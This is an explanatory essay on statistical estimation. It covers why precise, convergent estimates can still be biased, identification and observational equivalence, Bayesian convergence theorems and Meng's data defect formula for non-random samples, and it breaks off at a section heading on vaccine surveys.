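# Why precise, convergent estimates can be wrong, and how to find bias that the data do not show

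## What it means for an estimate to converge, and what it means for it to be right

Statistical estimation uses data to work out a quantity that nobody can observe directly or in full, such as the average income of a country, the effect of a drug or the mass of a particle. Every estimate differs from the true value, and this error has two parts. Random error varies from one sample to the next and averages out as data accumulate. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same each time the procedure is repeated. The usual measures of precision reflect only random error. So an estimate can look very exact and still be wrong, and more data of the same kind will make it look more exact without removing the bias. Statisticians, econometricians, epidemiologists and experimental physicists have each developed their own ways of finding or limiting bias.

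The physicist E. T. Jaynes illustrated the problem with an old fable. Jaynes (1995), in *Sufficiency, Ancillarity, and All That*, a draft chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, supposed that each person in China knows the Emperor's height to within a metre, and that there are a billion people to ask. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the average of all the answers ought to be good to a metre divided by 31,600, or 0.03 millimetres. But almost none of the billion has ever seen the Emperor. They have talked about him, and Jaynes's diagnosis is that the talk has produced a common picture, a piece of folklore, around which the answers scatter. The average measures the folklore very precisely. (Jaynes died in 1998, and the finished book, which American Scientist's *Honesty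 in Inference* (2004) reviewed, came out in 2003.)

Richard Feynman had already told much the same story about the length of the Emperor's nose. In *Judging Books by Their Covers*, a chapter of *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalled serving in 1964 on the commission that chose California's school mathematics books. One publisher missed the deadline and sent in a book with covers and blank pages. Six of the ten commission members turned in a rating for it anyway, and the average was slightly higher than the ratings of the two finished books in the same set. Feynman guessed that the teachers and officials who supplied the ratings were busy, and that each assumed the many other readers would make up for a careless one.

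Jaynes stresses that the answers in his fable depend on one another, since people have heard the same gossip. But the estimate could still be wrong if each person guessed alone. Most would presumably pick a height near that of the men they know, perhaps adding a little for an emperor, and the average would settle there just as firmly. The estimate is wrong because the answers centre on the wrong height.

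### Error, bias and consistency

The estimand is the quantity one wants to know, in this case the Emperor's height. The estimator is the rule that turns data into a guess at the estimand, in this case asking everyone and taking the mean. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the statistician R. A. Fisher complained that his colleagues used the same name for the true value and the calculated one, so that "mean" or "standard deviation" could refer to either. He thought this confusion had held the theory back.

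The standard definitions of the two kinds of error come from the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement, whether or not the error and its causes are known. If an analyst knows the size of a systematic error, a correction removes it, so the danger comes from unknown errors. The JCGM's definition also requires a reference value to measure the error against, such as a measurement standard of negligible uncertainty, and repeated readings do not supply one.

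*Systematic errors*, a teaching text from Columbia University's Nevis Laboratories, describes someone who measures the same table every day with a plastic ruler. The readings scatter because the light changes and the person's head tilts differently, and the scatter gives the size of the random error. If the ruler has shrunk since it was made, every reading is off by the same proportion, but the scatter looks exactly as it would with a perfect ruler. In physics, this systematic error is often larger than the random error. The same text reproduces an error table from the ATLAS experiment for the mass of the top quark, in which the systematic errors outweigh the statistical error. The largest of them comes from the theoretical modelling of radiation before and after the collision.

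The standard error is the typical size of the random error. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation σ, it is σ/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it. Jaynes wrote the total error of an average roughly as S ± R/√N, where S is the systematic error common to all N readings and R is the typical random error of a single reading, so taking more readings shrinks R/√N but not S.

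A more exact version uses the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth over many repetitions of the study. Split that distance into two pieces: how far the estimate lies from its own long-run average, and how far that average lies from the truth. When one squares the sum and takes the average, the cross term vanishes, because the first piece averages zero. What remains is

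mean squared error = bias² + σ²/n.

As n grows, the second term goes to zero and the first does not move. (Textbooks also speak of bias where an estimator is slightly off in small samples and the offset fades as n grows. That sort does little harm in large samples. The trouble comes from a bias that does not depend on n.)

Jaynes drew from his formula a rule of thumb that he called crude but useful. Unless you know that the systematic error is less than about a third of the random error of a single reading, you cannot be sure that the average of a million readings is any better than the average of ten. If the systematic error S is a third of R, the random error of a single reading, then the random error of an average of ten is R/√10, or 0.32R, which is about the same size as S. The other 999,990 readings can remove only this random error, so the average of a million is almost certainly off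 by about 0.33R, while the two errors in an average of ten may happen to cancel.

Consistency is the property that people most often mistake for a guarantee against such errors. Fisher's criterion was that an estimator, when calculated from the whole population, should equal the quantity being estimated. The modern definition is that, as the data grow, the probability that the estimate falls within any chosen distance of the true value approaches one. Both definitions assume that the data come from the right population in the right way. Fisher wrote that every practical statistician must frequently ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" Asking a billion people for the Emperor's height gives a random sample of opinions, and the mean is a consistent estimator of the average opinion, which may differ from his height. The Russian statistician Chuprov complained as early as 1918, in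 a passage collected in *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021), that most statisticians relied blindly on larger numbers for any degree of certainty they liked.

### How more data can make an interval worse

Researchers usually report an estimate with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data. For a mean, the usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Coverage is the share of these intervals that would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. The nominal coverage is the share the method is designed to achieve, here 95%, and the actual coverage may differ.

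The 95% is how often the rule would produce an interval containing the true value over repeated studies. Once a study has produced its interval, that interval either contains the true value or does not. Even trained people find this difficult. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Hoekstra and colleagues showed 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made no meaningful difference. More important for this report, the rule achieves 95% only if the bias is zero or negligible, because the figure of 1.96 comes from a normal curve centred on the true value.

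Suppose it is not. Take observations with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an estimator with a constant bias of 0.02. This is roughly the situation of a poll in a close two-way race that leans two percentage points towards one candidate. With 100 respondents the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the bias amounts to 0.4 standard errors. The interval contains the truth whenever the estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of it. Measured in standard errors from the truth, the estimates follow a normal curve centred on 0.4 instead of 0. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z,

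coverage = Φ(1.96 − 0.4) − Φ(−1.96 − 0.4) = Φ(1.56) − Φ(−2.36) = 0.941 − 0.009 ≈ 0.93.

The loss is too small to notice. The same calculation for larger samples gives the table below, where the last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Observations | Standard error | Half-width of interval | Bias in standard errors | Coverage | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.4 | 93% | 0.054 |
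| 625 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 1 | 83% | 0.028 |
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2 | 48% | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 4 | 2% | 0.021 |

At 2,500 observations the interval extends 0.0196 to either side of the estimate, just short of the bias of 0.02. It contains the true value only when random error happens to move the estimate back toward that value, which occurs a little less than half the time. At 10,000 observations random error has to move the estimate back by more than two standard errors, which occurs about one time in fifty. The interval narrows as the sample grows, but its centre stays 0.02 away from the true value on average.

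The estimate's typical total error falls all the way down the last column, but it can never fall below 0.02. This is the typical error of an estimate from 625 unbiased observations, so no amount of the biased data can reduce the typical error below that of a clean sample of 625. The reported uncertainty, however, becomes more misleading as the sample grows. At 10,000 observations, a researcher would report a margin of 0.01 around a figure that is off by about 0.02.

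The result does not depend on the numbers chosen here. *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions using Bayesian Statistics and Extreme Value Theory* (2024), a paper on forecasting the worst conditions on a radio link, shows that if a two-sided interval narrows to a point, any non-zero bias sends its coverage to zero. For a one-sided bound, coverage goes to either zero or one, depending on the direction of the bias, so a bound may hold every time only because its error is on the safe side. The paper also notes, fairly, that an interval that narrowly misses the true value may still be accurate enough to use. Whether an error of 0.02 matters depends on the decision, and in a close election it can change the forecast winner.

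This happens in real surveys. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) also derives the result that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a small survey's intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while a far larger survey's intervals had almost no chance of containing it.

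### Three things called convergence

People say a result "has converged" in at least three situations, and it is easy to assume that what is reassuring in one is equally reassuring in another.

An estimate converges when it stops moving as data come in. If we plot the running average of the poll above against the number of respondents, the line wobbles at first and then flattens. Without the bias, the curve would have the same shape but be 0.02 lower, so a flat line does not show that the estimate has converged to the estimand. Whether we could distinguish the two curves with any amount of this kind of data is a separate question, called identification.

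An algorithm converges when further computing no longer changes its output. Statisticians have studied convergence most closely in Bayesian statistics, where the answer is a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value given the model and the data. For most realistic models, nobody can write this distribution in a usable form, so a computer samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method is a random walk, or chain, that visits each value in proportion to its probability once it has run long enough for its starting point not to matter. Analysts start several chains at different points and compare them with a statistic called R̂ ("R-hat"), which is essentially the square root of the total variance across all the chains divided by the average variance within a chain. If the chains are exploring the same region, the two variances are nearly equal and R̂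 is close to 1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) describes R̂ as probably the most widely used convergence check and the main one in packages with hundreds of thousands of users in total.

If a posterior distribution has two separate peaks and all the chains start near the same one, they can explore only that peak, agree with one another and give an R̂ near 1, while the second peak never appears in the output. This is why *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* recommends widely scattered starting points, which reduce the risk without removing it. *Flexible and efficient Bayesian pharmacometrics modeling using Stan and Torsten, Part I* (2021), a guide to modelling how drugs move through the body, warns that all the chains may have the same bias even when R̂ is about 1. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves,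 for one family of these algorithms, that a diagnostic computed from the simulation's own output has a real chance of passing an inaccurate run as well as an accurate one.

Even a flawless run does not show that the model is right or the data are sound, because the algorithm computes only what the model and data imply. If an analyst fits a model to the biased poll by simulation and then runs the chains a thousand times longer, the computing error nearly disappears, but the estimate is still 0.02 too high.

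Successive studies converge when their results come to agree, but they can agree and still be wrong if they share a source of error. The French mathematician Cournot made this point about arithmetic in the nineteenth century, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation, 2019). If two people doing the same calculation each go wrong one time in twenty, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 400 only if their errors are independent. Cournot noted that it can be higher if both use the same faulty method or table. If, say, the table has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong at the entry they need, the chance that everyone using it is wrong is at least 1 in 100, however many people repeat the calculation.

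## Ask what the data could ever settle

A survey asks one yes-or-no question to estimate what share of a population would say yes. Of the people contacted, 60% reply, and 70% of those who reply say yes. If 70% of the people who didn't reply would also say yes, the population share is 70%. If only 20% of them would, the share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The data are the same in both cases, with 42% of the people contacted saying yes, 18% saying no and 40% not answering. A million contacts would bring in about 600,000 answers, from which the researcher could estimate that 70% of the population would say yes, with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. If the population is in fact evenly split, that estimate is wrong by more than 300 standard errors.

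Before trusting an estimate that has converged, it helps to ask whether an unlimited supply of the same kind of data would be enough to determine the estimand. This is the question of identification, and its answer does not depend on sample size.

### States, distributions and the identified set

In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans divided statistical inference into two steps. The first, where random error arises, goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generated them. The second goes from that distribution to the quantities of interest. To study the second step alone, Koopmans supposed that the investigator knows the complete distribution, which no finite amount of data can supply. A quantity is identifiable if its value follows from the distribution and the model. Koopmans was summing up several years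 of work by researchers connected with the Cowles Commission, an American institute for mathematical economics.

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, put the idea in general form. Write θ for the estimand and P for the distribution of the observable data. A model is a set M of pairs (θ, P). A pair belongs to M if the researcher's assumptions allow the estimand to be θ while the data follow P. The identified set for a given P contains every value of θ that the model pairs with it:

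Θ_I(P) = {θ : (θ, P) ∈ M}.

If this set has exactly one member for every P the model allows, the estimand is point-identified. Two states of the world with the same P are observationally equivalent.

In the survey, P consists of the three numbers 42%, 18% and 40%. If a researcher assumes nothing about the silent, the model pairs this P with a range of values that includes 50% and 70%. If the researcher assumes that the silent think like the people who replied, the model is smaller and pairs P with 70% alone. The estimand is now point-identified, and the share of yeses among the replies is a consistent estimator of it, but the identification comes from the assumption, not the data. Someone who assumed that exactly 20% of the silent would say yes could also claim an identified estimand and a consistent estimator, and would arrive at 50%.

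### Why no method can get round it

The survey is an instance of a general result with a short proof. Let A and B be two states of the world with the same P but different values of the estimand, θ_A and θ_B, and let d be the distance between these values. In the survey, d is 20 percentage points.

An estimator uses only the data and sometimes random numbers. Both have the same distribution in states A and B at every sample size, so the estimate does too, and it is equally likely to fall between 69% and 71% in either state.

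Suppose the estimator is consistent in A. As the data grow, the probability that it falls within d/2 of θ_A approaches one. That probability must also approach one in B, where any estimate within d/2 of θ_A is more than d/2 from θ_B. So in B the estimator converges to θ_A, the wrong value, and no estimator can be consistent in both states.

The argument also limits how accurate an estimate can be in finite samples. An estimate cannot be within d/2 of both values at once, so the probabilities of these two events add up to at most one, and at least one of them is a half or less. In the survey, any method, with any number of respondents, is therefore off by 10 points or more at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

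Testing does no better. A test that has to choose between A and B will choose A with the same probability a whichever state is true. It is therefore right with probability a in state A and 1 − a in state B, which averages to one half, the same as tossing a coin. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will detect the other state only 5% of the time.

The data alone cannot identify the bias. If an estimator converges on c in both states, its bias is c − θ_A in state A and c − θ_B in state B. In the survey, the share of yeses among replies converges on 70%, so the bias is zero in one state and 20 points in the other. If a rule could estimate the bias consistently in both states, subtracting its result from the original estimate would give an estimator that converged on θ_A in A and on θ_B in B. No such estimator exists, because A and B produce the same distribution of data, so no such rule exists.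 Correcting for the bias therefore requires information from outside these data.

The same reasoning applies to confidence intervals. If a rule for constructing intervals covers the truth at least 95% of the time in both worlds, its intervals must contain the value 70% at least 95% of the time in one world and the value 50% at least as often in the other. Both worlds produce the same distribution of data, so at least 90% of the intervals must contain both values and therefore be at least 20 points wide. This holds whether there are a hundred respondents or a million. The researcher's narrow interval around 70% has its stated coverage only if the assumption about nonrespondents is correct.

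The 70% estimate could still be right if the people who didn't reply think like those who did. But any reason to believe they do has to come from somewhere other than the replies.

Researchers sometimes work knowingly with estimands of this kind. Ge and Ham (2026), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, study a common way of judging a policy, which is to compare how an outcome changed in a group that the policy affected with how it changed in another group. The comparison gives the effect of the policy if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Ge and Ham let hidden traits break this assumption. If, say, the affected group has two units more of some trait, and each unit adds 0.5 more to the outcome in the later period than in the earlier one, the comparison is off by 2 × 0.5 = 1 at any sample size. They examine three versions of the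 method, two of which first match similar members of the two groups, and show that each one converges as the data grow. The effect is not point-identified and all three versions can be biased, so Ge and Ham ask only which version has the smallest error under their assumptions.

### Supply, demand and a prankster

Koopmans's own example was the market for a single good. Buyers want less of it when the price rises, and sellers offer more. An economist sees only the price and the quantity at which the two sides meet in each period, while both demand and supply shift from one period to the next for reasons that nobody observes. With invented numbers, let the true relations be

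demand: q = 100 − 2p + u
supply: q = 10 + 2p + v,

where p is the price, q the quantity, and u and v the unobserved shifts, which average zero. Every observed price and quantity satisfies both equations, and so it also satisfies any weighted average of them. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the truth, adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation, and announces the result as demand. The prankster then mixes the two in the proportions two-fifths and three-fifths and calls that supply. Here the mixtures are

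false demand: q = 70 − (2/3)p + u′
false supply: q = 46 + (2/5)p + v′,

where u′ and v′ are the same mixtures of u and v. False demand falls with price and false supply rises with it, as economic theory requires, and both equations fit every observation exactly. No number of observations will expose the prankster.

Both versions put the price at 22.5 and the quantity at 55 in an average period, but they forecast different effects from a tax. If the government taxed sellers 8 per unit, sales would fall by 8 units under the true equations and by 2 under the false ones. Unless there has been such a tax before, past prices and quantities cannot show which forecast is right.

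An economist who regresses quantity on price will still get an answer, and a larger sample will make it more precise. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* warns that such a regression is unique but need not correspond to any economic behaviour, and that people may mistake it for a supply curve because its slope is positive. In the market above, if u and v are independent and u has three times the variance of v, the estimated slope converges to +1, while the true slopes are −2 for demand and +2 for supply.

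Koopmans showed how to tell a demand equation apart from a mixture of supply and demand that could pass for it. Suppose the good is a crop, and rainfall affects the harvest but not what buyers want, and is unrelated to the other shifts in supply and demand. Any mixture that includes some of the supply equation then contains rainfall, which doesn't belong in a demand equation, so the mixture can no longer pass for demand. Rainfall shifts supply while demand stays the same on average, so the resulting prices and quantities trace out the demand curve, and demand is identified. Supply is not, because mixing some demand into it introduces no new variable. To identify supply as well, the economist needs a variable that affects only buyers, such as their income. Koopmans also gave a minimum requirement for linear systems of G equations, which is that an equation can be identified only if it leaves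 out at least G − 1 of the system's variables.

This kind of identification assumes that rain has no effect on buyers. It also requires rain to affect supply, which the economist can check from the data, given the rest of the model. The same data can identify one quantity but not another. In another of Koopmans's cases, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply depends on neither. Enough data will then determine the relative importance of the two incomes, but will leave the effect of price on demand entirely undetermined.

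### A model can fit perfectly and still mislead

Andrews and colleagues recommend distinguishing two ways an assumption can fail. In the first, the true P does not appear in any of the model's (θ, P) pairs, so the model misdescribes the data. They call this statistical misspecification, and a researcher with enough data can discover it. In the second, the true P appears in the model but is paired with the wrong θ, so the model describes the data correctly but misdescribes the link from the data to the estimand. They call any error in the pair econometric misspecification, which includes both cases. A model can therefore pass every test of fit and still give the wrong answer.

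Their example concerns random assignment, as in a trial where researchers give each person a random dose W of a drug and measure an outcome Y. The researchers assume that Y = α + βW, where the baseline α and the effect per unit of dose β both vary from person to person. If the model is correct, the slope of a regression of Y on W converges on the estimand, the average of β. Researchers can also check some of the model's consequences. For instance, the variance of Y among people who received a dose W must be a quadratic function of W, and some errors would break this pattern.

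But now suppose that assignment is not random. Among people with the same baseline, everyone on one side of the median for β gets a dose of zero, and the others get random doses. Say the more responsive half at every baseline gains 3 points per unit of dose on average and the less responsive half gains 1, so the true average is 2. If the less responsive half gets zero, their response to the drug is never observed. Their outcomes are their baselines, which have the same distribution as the other half's because the split was made within each baseline. The data therefore look exactly as they would if the average gain across everyone were 3 points per unit and a fair coin had decided who got zero. That hypothetical trial satisfies the model in full, so the real one passes every check, and the estimated slope converges to 3. If the more responsive half had got zero instead, it would have converged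 to 1.

Such a neat split is unlikely to happen by accident, and a cruder one might be detectable in a trial with many doses. But the most common design has only two doses, drug or no drug, and Andrews and colleagues point out that almost any distribution of data is then compatible with the model. If doctors quietly give the drug to the healthier patients, the treatments and outcomes alone will look just like those of a fair trial of a better drug. A record of how the doctors chose patients would reveal the bias.

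### Whether rational learners must reach the truth

Several well-known theorems in Bayesian statistics seem to imply that a conclusion is safe if careful people have converged on it. In Bayesian statistics, a person starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it as evidence arrives. According to the theorems, people who do this will converge on the truth, and on one another's opinions, from a wide range of starting points.

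When there are only two hypotheses, each observation multiplies the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of someone who hears the results of tossing a coin and has to work out whether it favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. After 67 heads and 33 tails, the odds have grown by a factor of 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, which overwhelms almost any prior. But a nickel and a dime with the same bias are equally likely to land heads, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1 and the odds never change. A person who starts out 90% sure that the coin is a nickel will still be 90% sure after a billion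 tosses.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem gives conditions under which data can settle which hypothesis is true. It assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses, that the observations are independent given the hypothesis, and that the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero. If the hypotheses also imply different probabilities for the observations, the posterior probability of the true one approaches one as observations accumulate, except on a set of data sequences whose total probability is zero. The requirement that the hypotheses imply different probabilities is also called identification.

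Later theorems are more general but have a condition of the same sort. Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob showed that if the complete, infinite record of data would settle a hypothesis, a Bayesian must be certain that her probability for it will go to one if it is true and to zero if it is false. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) lists two requirements for this result. The hypothesis must be identifiable from the observations, and the probabilities must be countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version for hypotheses in a formal language, which may include theoretical terms. They required that any two possible states differ in at least one observation.

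QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two people with different priors who watch the same stream of data. If the first gives some probability to everything the second considers possible, the second must be certain that their forecasts of all future data will merge. If the condition holds in both directions, both must be certain. Without it, their forecasts can stay as far apart as two forecasts can be. The lecture simulates a sceptic who starts out giving a coin an 11% chance of heads and an optimist who gives it 89%. The true chance is 65%, and after 600 tosses their estimates are about 64% and 65%.

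According to Parmigiani's slides *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), the theorem means that all rational and not too opinionated people will agree, given enough common data. That is true of their forecasts of further data. In the survey, one person may believe that the people who did not reply are like those who did, and another that only 20% of the non-respondents would say yes. Both give the next contact a 42% chance of a yes, an 18% chance of a no and a 40% chance of no reply. Their forecasts agree before the first interview, but their estimates for the population will differ by 20 points however long the survey runs.

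The theorems therefore presuppose identification. How much comfort they offer when they do apply is disputed. Belot accuses Bayesians of a mandatory arrogance, since they have to be certain of eventual success even at tasks where failure is typical. In one such task, the digits of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s appear one at a time, and the question is whether the sequence is periodic. The whole sequence would settle this, but no finite part of it does. Belot calls a person open-minded if, whatever has appeared so far, some continuations would raise her probability that the sequence is periodic to a half or more and others would bring it below a half. An adversary who knows her prior can then choose digits that move her probability back and forth between these two ranges forever.

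Belot proves that the sequences on which the Bayesian's probability never settles are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence by a finite block. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always force the result into that set. Here the second player can do this by adding, on each turn, a block that pushes the Bayesian's probability up and then down again. Yet by the convergence theorem she must give this set a probability of zero.

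The philosopher Simon Huttegger, quoted in Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* (2024), replies that topology deals with closeness and limits, and probability with rational degrees of belief, so there is no reason to expect a topologically large set to be probable. An example from Zaffora Blando strongly supports this reply. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads tends to one half with probability one, but the sequences in which this happens are topologically atypical. Anyone who used topological typicality as a guide to belief would have to expect the share of heads not to tend to one half.

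In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Adam Elga answers Belot differently. The convergence theorem needs countable additivity, which some Bayesians have never accepted as a requirement of rationality. Without it, a person may admit some chance that her opinions will never reach the truth. Gong and colleagues object to giving up countable additivity because, they show, some of the probabilities this permits are deceptive, meaning that with positive probability the person becomes certain of a falsehood and cannot tell this from becoming certain of a truth. She will act on her certainty either way, so her earlier admission that she might fail makes no difference to anything she does.

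Zaffora Blando works out where the clash arises. Some quantities can be determined to within any tolerance from enough digits of data, as when successive readings give further digits of a temperature. For these, a person whose prior gives some probability to every finite string of data converges on the truth along every sequence, so the charge of arrogance does not apply. Sufficiently complex kinds of question always include cases like Belot's.

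A 1963 result by David Freedman, which Belot also reports, is more troubling in practice than the periodic sequences. When each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, a Bayesian converges on the true probabilities as long as her prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, this is no longer enough. For any two hypotheses, some prior does not rule out the first but leads to ever greater confidence in the second when the first is true. Other priors avoid this problem, but a person cannot tell from how confident she becomes whether she started with one of them. As Zaffora Blando notes, the certainty in these theorems is always relative to the person's own prior, with no outside guarantee that she will succeed.

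### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science call observational equivalence underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. John Stuart Mill pointed out in the nineteenth century that a hypothesis is not probably true merely because it accounts for all the known phenomena, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both do so. The econometrician Charles Manski (2026) quotes Mill in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* and argues that identification is the same problem in mathematical form. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters. Philip Kitcher called it a "philosopher's problem", and Kyle Stanford, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judged that most of his colleagues now consider it minor, though he thought the question still open. Manski's evidence comes from public policy, where researchers have to predict the results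 of measures that nobody has tried. He writes that identification is often a greater difficulty there than sampling error.

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this choice must be partly arbitrary, with simplicity and fruitfulness as guides. Manski objects that nobody has clearly defined simplicity or given a serious reason to expect the simpler theory to be true. He adds that Friedman never explained why scientists should choose one hypothesis at all rather than report what follows from each.

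The examples above support Manski's view. The simplest hypothesis about the survey is that the people who didn't reply think like those who did, but its simplicity is no evidence that it is true. In Koopmans's market, the true equations and the prankster's have the same form and the same number of terms, so neither set is simpler. Some defences of simplicity do not assume that the world is simple. Manski cites a recent one from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well rules learned from past data will predict new data. But observationally equivalent hypotheses predict the same new data, so a record of good prediction is no reason to prefer one to another.

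Manski recommends reporting the whole identified set and making decisions with that range in view. The range also depends on the kind of data. Two states are usually observationally equivalent only for a particular way of collecting data, and a different way can distinguish them. The prankster's equations would fail as soon as the government introduced the tax. In the survey, interviewers could pick 25 of the silent people at random and persist until all had answered. About 18 would say yes if the silent are like the people who replied, and about 5 would if the population is evenly split.

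## Check who or what got into the sample

In the survey above, the 40% of people who did not reply could shift the true share by 20 points, and the answers would not show it. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) derives a formula that links the size of such an error to how people got into the data. The formula applies to any sample mean, whether the researcher drew the sample at random or took whoever turned up.

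### An exact formula for the error

Number the members of a population from 1 to N. Let Y be the value of interest for each person, say 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let R be 1 if the data include that person and 0 if they do not. The average of R over the population is f, the fraction recorded. The sample mean adds up Y for the people in the data and divides by their number, which is the same as dividing the population average of R × Y by f. So

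error = average(RY)/f − average(Y) = (average(RY) − average(R) × average(Y)) / f.

The numerator is the covariance of R and Y across the population, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Y is σ. That of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Therefore

error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values of Y are more likely to be in the data, and negative if they are less likely. The second factor falls as the data cover more of the population, and the third measures how much Y varies between people. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whenever the recorded values are true. In the survey above, treat the people contacted as the whole population and suppose that half of them would say yes. Then f is 0.6, σ is 0.5 and the error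 is 0.2, so ρ is 0.2/(0.816 × 0.5), or about 0.49. This is a very strong correlation, but much weaker ones can also cause large errors.

To measure the damage, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have the same mean squared error. A random sample of size m from a large population has a mean squared error of σ²/m. Squaring the formula above gives ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ². If the two are equal, σ² cancels, and the effective sample size is

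n_eff = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

Strictly, ρ² here is its average over repeated data collection by the same method. The number of answers enters this expression only through f, the share of the population that answered.

### How 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

Meng guessed that all the polls in the last weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign had together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million of 231.6 million people. Meng took the size of ρ for supporting Donald Trump to be 0.005, so

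n_eff = (0.01/0.99) × (1/0.005²) = 0.0101 × 40,000 ≈ 404.

In an evenly divided electorate with a 1% response rate, a correlation of only 0.005 means that 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters answered, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. Trump's share of the answers would then be 95/200, or 47.5%. That error of 2.5 points equals the standard error of a random sample of 400. Anyone who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, and their estimate would be about 76 standard errors from the true value. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data makes us surer of a wrong answer.

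The figure of 400 is rough. If the population is the 137 million people who voted, and the response gap is still 0.1 percentage points, the same answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 1,150.

Meng could not have calculated ρ from the polls. Everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the sample holds no information about how R varies with Y. The figure of 0.005 came from the election result. Meng took 35,829 respondents to a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, whom public records showed to have voted, and compared their answers with the official count in each state. For Trump, the state values of ρ centred close to −0.005, and for Hillary Clinton they centred on about zero. (The two need not mirror each other, because respondents could also be undecided or choose someone else.)

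### Why the size of the population matters

Statistics courses teach that the size of the population hardly affects the accuracy of a random sample. Meng's formula shows what this depends on. Dividing the error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size gives

error in standard errors = ρ × √(N − 1).

Under random sampling, ρ is typically about 1/√N in size, so ρ√N is about 1 whatever the population. If people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ depends on their habits, and there is no reason to expect it to shrink as N grows. With ρ at 0.005, the error is about 6 standard errors in a state with 1.4 million voters and nearly 19 in a state with 14 million.

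This result assumes that ρ is the same in both places, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that a poll collects 1,000 answers on an evenly split question and that ρ is 0.005. In a town of 100,000 people the error is 2.5 points. In a country of 10 million it is 25 points, which would require people on one side to be three times as likely to answer as people on the other. Living in a larger country would not create such a difference. The result is more realistic when the sampling fraction is the same everywhere, as it roughly is across states in the election survey. Then states with the same response habits have the same ρ and the same error in percentage points, but larger states supply more answers and so have narrower intervals around the wrong value.

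Meng checked the rule by plotting the logarithm of each state's error, in standard errors, against the logarithm of its number of voters. The slope should be 0.5 if ρ is constant and zero if there is no selective response. It was 0.44 (standard error 0.09) for Trump and 0.15 (standard error 0.16) for Clinton.

Large datasets can still be the better choice if they cover most of the population. Meng compares a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The second factor of the formula is about 26 times smaller for the records, so they give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, that threshold falls to 13 times. In Meng's example, non-response makes the survey's ρ five times what chance alone would produce, so the records give the better estimate if their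 ρ is below 0.0068 at 80% coverage or below 0.0034 at 50%. Some values of ρ in the election data fall between these limits, so Meng would trust the 80% records but not be confident about the 50% ones.

### Three surveys of the same vaccine

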